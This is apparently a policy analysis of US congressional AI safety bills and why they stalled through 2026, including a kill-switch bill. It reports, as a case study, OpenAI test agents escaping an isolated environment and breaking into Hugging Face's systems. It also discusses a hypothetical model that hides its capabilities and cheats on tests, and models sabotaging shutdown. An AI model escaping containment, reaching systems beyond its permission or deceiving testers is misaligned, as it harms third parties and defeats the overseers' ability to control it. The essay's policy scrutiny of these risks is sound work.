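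The invented model's deception of its testers should count as scheming under the bill, even though they have learned only that it hides its capabilities. The bill mentions a system "hiding its true capabilities and objectives" only as an example of deceiving designers or operators.

However, recognising an incident doesn't let the department stop it. The company selling the hypothetical model could ignore the advice in the department's report and release the model in September as planned.

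The department would have more influence over a company that refused to cooperate. Suppose it had asked OpenAI for its records on 21 July, the day the public learned of OpenAI's role, and OpenAI had sent nothing until it published its technical report on 26 August. If the department treated this as a refusal, OpenAI would have owed at least $36 million for the 36 days. It might also have had to stop selling GPT-5.6 Sol until it complied, if each day of providing access counts as deploying the model. But OpenAI could have ended both penalties by handing over the records, without changing how it used either model.

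### When would the government have found out?

None of the four proposals would have guaranteed that the government heard about the break-in before the public did. Only the licensing framework includes incident reports, and even those might not have arrived before OpenAI announced its role, a day after discovering it. The important delay came earlier, between the first warnings and the break-in.

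Even a strict reporting duty might not have closed that gap, because OpenAI's on-call staff thought the test could safely continue and probably wouldn't have thought they had anything to report. A report made at the FRONTIER Act's deadline, 72 hours after the alert on 27 June, would have given officials eleven days' warning before the attack on Hugging Face began. Testers from the Energy Department might have noticed the problem themselves, but only if they had been watching an in-house research model during its training and evaluation.

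Under the institute bills, events would have gone much as they did in July 2026. OpenAI had agreed to voluntary government testing two years earlier, but that agreement did not require it to explain the break-in to anyone. On 23 July the White House was monitoring the incident, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). The next day Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI intended to release more details but had given no timeline. Under the Senate version, the institute would not have shared anything that OpenAI gave it and called confidential.

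The licensing framework would have made more of this public. The version on Senator Blumenthal's website includes a public database of significant incidents, which would presumably have included an entry for Hugging Face. The framework would also require developers to tell users about a model's limitations and safety, so the invented company's customers might have learned in September that the new model cheats on tests.

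Hugging Face could also have sued under the framework, but it might not have wanted to, because its chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. State attorneys general would have been more likely to put pressure on OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August without needing a new federal law.

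### The AI Kill Switch Act

None of the four proposals included the power to order a company to shut down a model that was already running. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security that power. Lieu had also sponsored the much weaker House institute bill of 2024.

Both news reports and its sponsors connected the bill to the break-in. But the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) noted that the announcement only later cited the attack as an example. Lieu gave a different reason in an article, where he complained that the government had no option between "do nothing" and "a shutdown felt around the world". He was apparently thinking of the government's action against two American models in June.

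The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer AI systems to others and earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. It would cover systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, regardless of the number of operations. Companies would have to keep the ability to cut off users, stop a system from running, or shut it down completely. Stuart Russell urged the Senate in 2023 to require something similar. Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

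After deciding that such an incident had occurred, the homeland security secretary could order a proportionate response, from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Disobeying the order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, twenty times the maximum in the Romney bill.

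The secretary could act before anyone was hurt, because sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding an ability or action from a monitoring system is itself a covered incident. But one of these must already have happened, so a frightening test result would not be enough. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", which is broader than the power in the draft.

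The draft may not cover the Hugging Face break-in. A covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could reply that the test took place in the isolated environment, so anything the agents did at Hugging Face was outside it. That is the more sensible reading, but a company facing a shutdown would argue that the break-in occurred during testing.

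OpenAI could also argue that the incident falls outside the draft's definition of loss of control, which is a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. OpenAI concluded that its models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test, as it had asked them to do, so it could say that only their method was unintended. The government would have to treat getting into Hugging Face's database as a separate goal, or rely on the draft's examples, which include changing safety restrictions without permission. The Energy bill avoids this difficulty because operating beyond the intended scope is enough.

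An order would also have come too late to prevent this break-in. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI ended the tests on 20 July and had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July, but its report to Homeland Security would not have been due until 4 August. The power would be more useful against a company that didn't know how to shut down its model, or didn't want to because the model was earning a lot of money.

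The exception for testing is sensible because researchers shouldn't have to notify Homeland Security every time they deliberately get a model to misbehave. Congress could keep the exception for behaviour that stays inside the test environment and remove it for anything that gets out. This would settle whether the Hugging Face break-in counts as a reportable incident. It wouldn't help with a model that fails its tests on purpose, because that behaviour stays inside the test environment.

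## Why none of the proposals became law

The plan for a permanent AI Safety Institute got the furthest of the four proposals. Committees in both the House and the Senate approved versions of it, but none of the four got a floor vote.

| Proposal | Furthest stage | Committee vote | Cosponsors | Companion bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing framework (2023) | Never introduced as a bill | None | None | None |
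| Institute bill, Senate (S. 4178) | Sent to the full Senate, 18 December 2024 | Approved by voice vote, 31 July 2024 | 8 | None identical, but H.R. 9497 was similar |
| Institute bill, House (H.R. 9497) | Approved in committee | Approved by voice vote, 11 September 2024 | 3 at introduction | None identical, but S. 4178 was similar |
| Romney bill (S. 5616) | Introduced, 19 December 2024 | None | 4 | None |
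| Energy testing bill (S. 2938) | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, 29 September 2025 | None | 2 | None |

The three bills from 2024 expired when the 118th Congress ended. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, is still formally pending. As of 5 December 2026, it has been with the Commerce Committee for 432 days and has 29 left before the 119th Congress ends. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action after the referral, and there is no sign of a markup since. Only one of the committee's 28 members, Marsha Blackburn, has cosponsored it.

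Public opinion doesn't explain why none of the proposals became law. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, though people who want guardrails may not care which department runs them.

Congress can also pass AI legislation. In February 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate, and President Trump supported it. A year later, the same two senators were trying to write an AI safety bill together without the president's support, and got stuck.

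### Timing

The Romney bill had no realistic chance of passing because it was introduced only fifteen days, including Christmas, before that Congress ended. Timing doesn't explain why his four cosponsors, who were all still in the Senate in 2025 after he retired, do not appear to have reintroduced it.

Senate leaders had been discussing AI for much of the previous two years. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, promised "exceedingly ambitious" bipartisan legislation (Jalonick, 2023, *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’*), then held a long series of private meetings with experts and company leaders. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the secrecy a "consequential mistake". They object mainly to the lack of transparency, but the process was also slow. It ended in May 2024 with a call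 for $32 billion in spending, according to the headline of Fortune's *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion* (2024). The accompanying roadmap from the Senate AI Working Group left legislation to the committees.

By then the Congress had less than eight months left. The Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework was eight months old and still had no legislative text. Cantwell's institute bill cleared committee at the end of July, and an election took up much of the remaining five months.

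Lack of time does not explain why S. 2938 has not become law. Lawmakers will have had 461 days to consider it by the time this Congress ends, about thirty times as long as they had for the Romney bill.

### The committee

Neither of S. 2938's original sponsors sits on the Commerce Committee, so the decision about a markup belonged to its chair, Ted Cruz.

Cruz was working on a different bill, by John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Klobuchar, which aides told Roll Call would build on an earlier measure about AI innovation and accountability. A chair negotiating his own bill has little reason to mark up someone else's, particularly one that would put the programme in a department his committee doesn't oversee. Blackburn could lobby him from inside the committee, but she also had her own 300-page draft to promote.

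This is a good explanation for why S. 2938 never got a markup but a poor one for why it isn't law, because a supportive chair hasn't been enough for other bills. Cantwell chaired Commerce herself in 2024, and her bill still died. The chair of the House science committee supported the 2026 bill to make the government's testing centre permanent, and it isn't law either.

### Floor votes

Schumer was majority leader while Cantwell's bill was waiting for a vote, and he was one of its cosponsors. He presumably would have passed it if that had taken little floor time. But Cruz opposed it, so it would probably have needed 60 votes and days of floor time, and Schumer also had to confirm judges and fund the government before Republicans took over. He seems more likely to have put this other work first than to have refused to call a vote.

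In 2026 congressional leaders were more openly reluctant. House Speaker Mike Johnson said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," and warned that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its lead over China, though none of the four proposals included one. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told Roll Call in mid-September that he saw no AI measure close to a vote, citing the tight schedule and other priorities. Thune was more positive, but he wasn't sure his own bill would advance.

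Some senators tried to get around the Senate schedule by asking for unanimous consent, which takes minutes. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to do this for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. According to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Kennedy thought that only his idea had a chance in the near term, and that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably afterwards.

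*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recorded that Republican senators blocked two attempts to fast-track AI safety bills that month, one of them by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, did pass the Senate, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026), so the chamber could still move quickly when nobody objected. We can infer little from a single objection about how many senators would have voted no, but it does show that supporters needed a leader willing to give them several days of floor time, which none of them had.

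### The White House

President Joe Biden was in office when the licensing framework stalled and the three 2024 bills died. His administration had created the AI Safety Institute, so White House opposition can't explain why Congress failed to make the institute permanent in 2024. Donald Trump's victory that November mattered mostly because it gave opponents a reason to wait.

Hawley introduced S. 2938 under Trump, a president of his own party who opposed most regulation of AI. A year later, Roll Call described Hawley's position as at odds with the White House and much of his party. Trump doesn't appear to have threatened to veto S. 2938 specifically, but he had little need to, because a majority leader rarely spends floor time on a bill that a president of the same party would dislike.

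Trump made his preferences clear in two executive orders. In the first, issued in December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked advisers to propose a national framework that would override many of those laws. The order did not create a federal safety regulator to replace them.

The second order, on 2 June 2026, dealt with frontier models directly. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), an earlier draft would have given the government access to some models for up to 90 days before release. Trump was expected to sign it on 21 May, but officials disagreed about how much oversight was compatible with innovation. The final version cut the period to 30 days and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

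The draft's 90 days is also the maximum length of a review under the Romney bill, but the office proposed in that bill could have refused a release at the end, whereas developers could ignore Trump's programme altogether. The episode suggests that some people in the administration wanted longer reviews of new models, and that opposition inside the White House was less uniform than the president's statements implied.

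Those statements became stronger in September 2026, after several current and former employees of AI companies warned that the technology could destroy humanity. Trump called the idea a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The removal of two models from the market in June had shown that the government did have power over them. But a law would matter most under a president who was less willing to use that power or used it badly.

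On 29 September, exactly a year after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, executives of the leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump on the safety of frontier models. Members of Congress who didn't want to vote could point to the accord and say that somebody was handling the problem, although a voluntary accord isn't a substitute for compulsory testing.

### State laws

Since 2025, much of the argument in Congress has been about whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. Preemption had little to do with the failure of the 2023 and 2024 proposals, because no state yet had a major law on frontier safety. California's governor signed the first one, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, the day S. 2938 was introduced.

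Earlier that year, Cruz had tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, which could pass the Senate with a simple majority. Senators, including Cruz, voted 99–1 to remove it. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, blamed the defeat on serious drafting flaws and the convoluted changes needed to satisfy the Senate's budget rules. The wording also covered more than Cruz's team said it did.

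The Senate's vote against the moratorium shows only that almost no senators were willing to remove state protections without replacing them. A senator could oppose the moratorium without supporting a federal regulator, whether to protect children from chatbots, defend states' rights, or keep California's rules until Congress wrote better ones.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass the moratorium, this time through the annual defence bill. The Office of Senator Markey sent a letter urging Democrats to vote against the whole bill if it included the moratorium, and complained that Trump had now endorsed the idea. Congress passed the bill in December without it. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes the bill's AI provisions as rules for how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Trump issued his order against state laws the same month.

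In June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act that would give the federal government audits and incident reports in exchange for barring states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. But Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the draft took "the current floor on state AI legislation" and made it a ceiling. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted it to override more state laws and worried that it did too little to protect innovation.

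I would not put this down to poor negotiating.

The main benefit of a federal AI law for AI companies and most Republican leaders would be overriding state laws. They have little reason to help pass a bill without that provision, but including it loses the support of many Democrats and safety groups. S. 2938 would make testing compulsory and offers the companies nothing in return.

The Senate reached the same impasse in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators were considering a legal duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state laws. The blocking power would have revived the central idea of the Romney bill. But Cantwell, who was outside the talks, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

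### Lobbying and election money

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on politics. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI regulation. It started with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

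Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, complained that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote in a post that Newsweek quoted.

The theory that industry spending blocked the bills is plausible for S. 2938, since a member who supported compulsory testing could expect a well-funded opponent. But the spending totals don't show that anyone changed a vote, and S. 2938 never came to a vote. The theory also poorly explains why the institute bills failed, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic supported the House version. Despite that support, Congress had not created a permanent institute by January 2025. Nor had it passed the ban on state AI laws that the industry wanted by that summer.

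Safety groups also pressured members of Congress. In June 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation, although she was one of the few members with a serious bill on catastrophic risk.

### Divided supporters

Trahan's biggest problem that month was opposition from her own party. On the day she and Obernolte released their draft, a House Democratic commission on AI said it couldn't support the draft because it did "not meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the draft's override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry groups also objected.

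Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, said it would have its own framework ready by the end of the year, for when Democrats controlled the House. This strategy was reasonable if he expected Democrats to win, since a majority could write a stronger bill. It also gave some of the people most interested in regulating AI a reason not to compromise in 2026.

Other Democrats disagreed about the goal itself. In February, Representative Sam Liccardo of California argued in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (2026) that "no amount of regulation will stop AI development" and that slowing innovation would let China write the rules. In June, Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take a 50% stake in the major AI companies, and by September he wanted to ban superintelligence.

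Supporters of a federal role had many bills to choose from. One put the Department of Energy in charge, another chose Commerce, and a third chose Homeland Security. Many of these ideas could fit into one law, but Congress would have had to agree on which agency would lead.

Disagreement within Congress explains the failure of the 2023 framework less well. Members never had to choose between it and a rival licensing bill, and its sponsors never drafted legislative text that others could dispute.

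### Was Congress waiting for an incident?

In 2023 and 2024 most of the dangers were predictions. It was reasonable to expect Congress to act once one of them occurred, as it often has after other events. Solender gave the example of Congress passing large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the pandemic began and rioters attacked the Capitol.

The summer of 2026 was a fairly good test of the idea that the bills stalled mainly because there had been no incident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, other companies disclosed incidents of their own, and in September an Anthropic researcher's resignation and warning about existential risk went viral. If the idea were right, at least one safety bill should have advanced soon afterwards.

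On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Hawley and Blumenthal demanded a vote on their own bill. On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House wrote to their leaders, calling the recent incidents "warning shots" and urging them to act "before true catastrophes occur". They noted that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills (Office of Representative Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

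The reaction faded within three weeks. In mid-September, the 11 committee-approved House bills that Saxena counted still had not received floor votes, and the House was about to leave for six weeks. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying, "I'm frustrated by that." He said any markup would have to wait for the lame duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

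By early December, well into that session, none of the four proposals had become law, and neither had the 2026 bills that developed their ideas. Newsweek still described AI bills as waiting in committee and looked ahead to January.

The committee votes are weaker evidence than they appear that Congress was responding to the break-in. On 25 June, almost two weeks before OpenAI's agents reached the internet, the House science committee approved the bill to make the testing centre permanent. Members were already worried about AI, and some of those 11 bills would have advanced without the break-in.

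The summer's incidents were also an imperfect test of whether AI incidents would lead Congress to pass a law. They came just before an election, when Congress does little and each party hopes to have more power afterwards. Nobody died at Hugging Face, and most voters had probably never heard of the company. A disaster that killed hundreds of people might still produce a law within weeks. But the incidents do count against the milder claim that Congress only needed proof that AI agents could act against their developers' wishes. Congress got that proof, and the old disputes over state laws, committee control and the president's wishes remained.

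### Company leaders ask for a law

The companies changed their position faster than Congress did. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI joined the pledge and paused training of its most capable models, according to Lau and colleagues.

In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His plan goes further than the Romney bill and would deal better with loss of control, since much of it would apply before any customer had used the model.

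Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". Hawley raised the same worry in 2023, and Anthropic could indeed afford resident evaluators and withstand a long wait more easily than a new competitor.

But the accusation of regulatory capture fits some parts of the plan better than others. A delay before using a stronger model would hurt the leading companies most, because they have the stronger models. The accusation also conflicts with Trump's own objection. In September he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and rules that ruined Anthropic would be unlikely to also protect it from competition. A better way to judge the risk of capture is to check who would write the tests under each bill and who could overrule the companies.

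Amodei expects the next few months to be "an intense time for AI legislation" and has said he will campaign for strong rules at the state and federal levels. His support removes one excuse for inaction, but it doesn't win Republican votes and may lose some among members who distrust the industry as much as Massie does.

### The midterms

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. They could hold as many as 56 Senate seats after victories in states such as Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026).

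More than half of voters said in exit polls that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, as Hickok and Rotenberg note. This does not by itself show a mandate for regulation, because the question combined AI with data centres, and a voter angry about electricity bills could give the same answer as one afraid of rogue agents. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign.

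The new majority will remove some of the obstacles. Cruz will lose the Commerce chair, which Cantwell is in line to take back, and Democratic leaders will decide what reaches the floor. The arithmetic is still difficult:

- With 56 seats, Democrats would need at least 4 Republican votes to end debate on a contested bill.
- If Trump vetoed it and every senator voted, they would need 11 Republicans to override him, as well as two-thirds of the House.

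A bill on the scale of S. 2938 might win four Republican supporters, since Hawley and Blackburn already support that bill, but winning eleven would be much harder. Trump's term lasts until January 2029, so his opposition could matter more in the next Congress than in this one, when Republican leaders kept most AI bills from reaching him.

Democrats also have to agree on what they want. In a letter, John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked for outside evaluation of models and protection against cyber and biological risks, and suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. He didn't say in the letter which agency would do any of this. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, wants mandatory independent evaluation and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

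### The select committee dispute

Much of the Democrats' discussion since September has been about which committee should handle AI. In late September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee, one set up for a particular subject (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for one too, and Hickenlooper took up the idea after the election. House Democrats were preparing a version with subpoena power, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

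Van Hollen prefers a joint committee of both chambers and more oversight of the industry by existing committees. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan also wants a joint committee, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946.

The history of S. 2938 is a good argument for such a change. Its sponsors worked on the subject in the Judiciary Committee, the programme would be at the Department of Energy, and the bill went to the Commerce Committee. A single committee could learn the subject properly and compare rival bills. Subpoenas would also help with incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where Congress depended largely on what OpenAI chose to publish.

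Many select committees can only investigate and must leave legislation to other committees. The atomic energy committee was powerful because it could write bills as well as hold hearings. Hickenlooper described a committee that would "complement the work of our other relevant committees", which suggests something weaker. Gallego's committee would have to cover workers, children, elections, privacy and energy use as well as national security (Office of Senator Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*), so catastrophic risk could easily get only a few hearings a year.

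A select committee would also risk repeating 2023, when senators spent nearly a year educating themselves and then handed the work back to the ordinary committees. If it could not mark up bills, a reintroduced S. 2938 would still have to wait for the Commerce chair to put it on the agenda.
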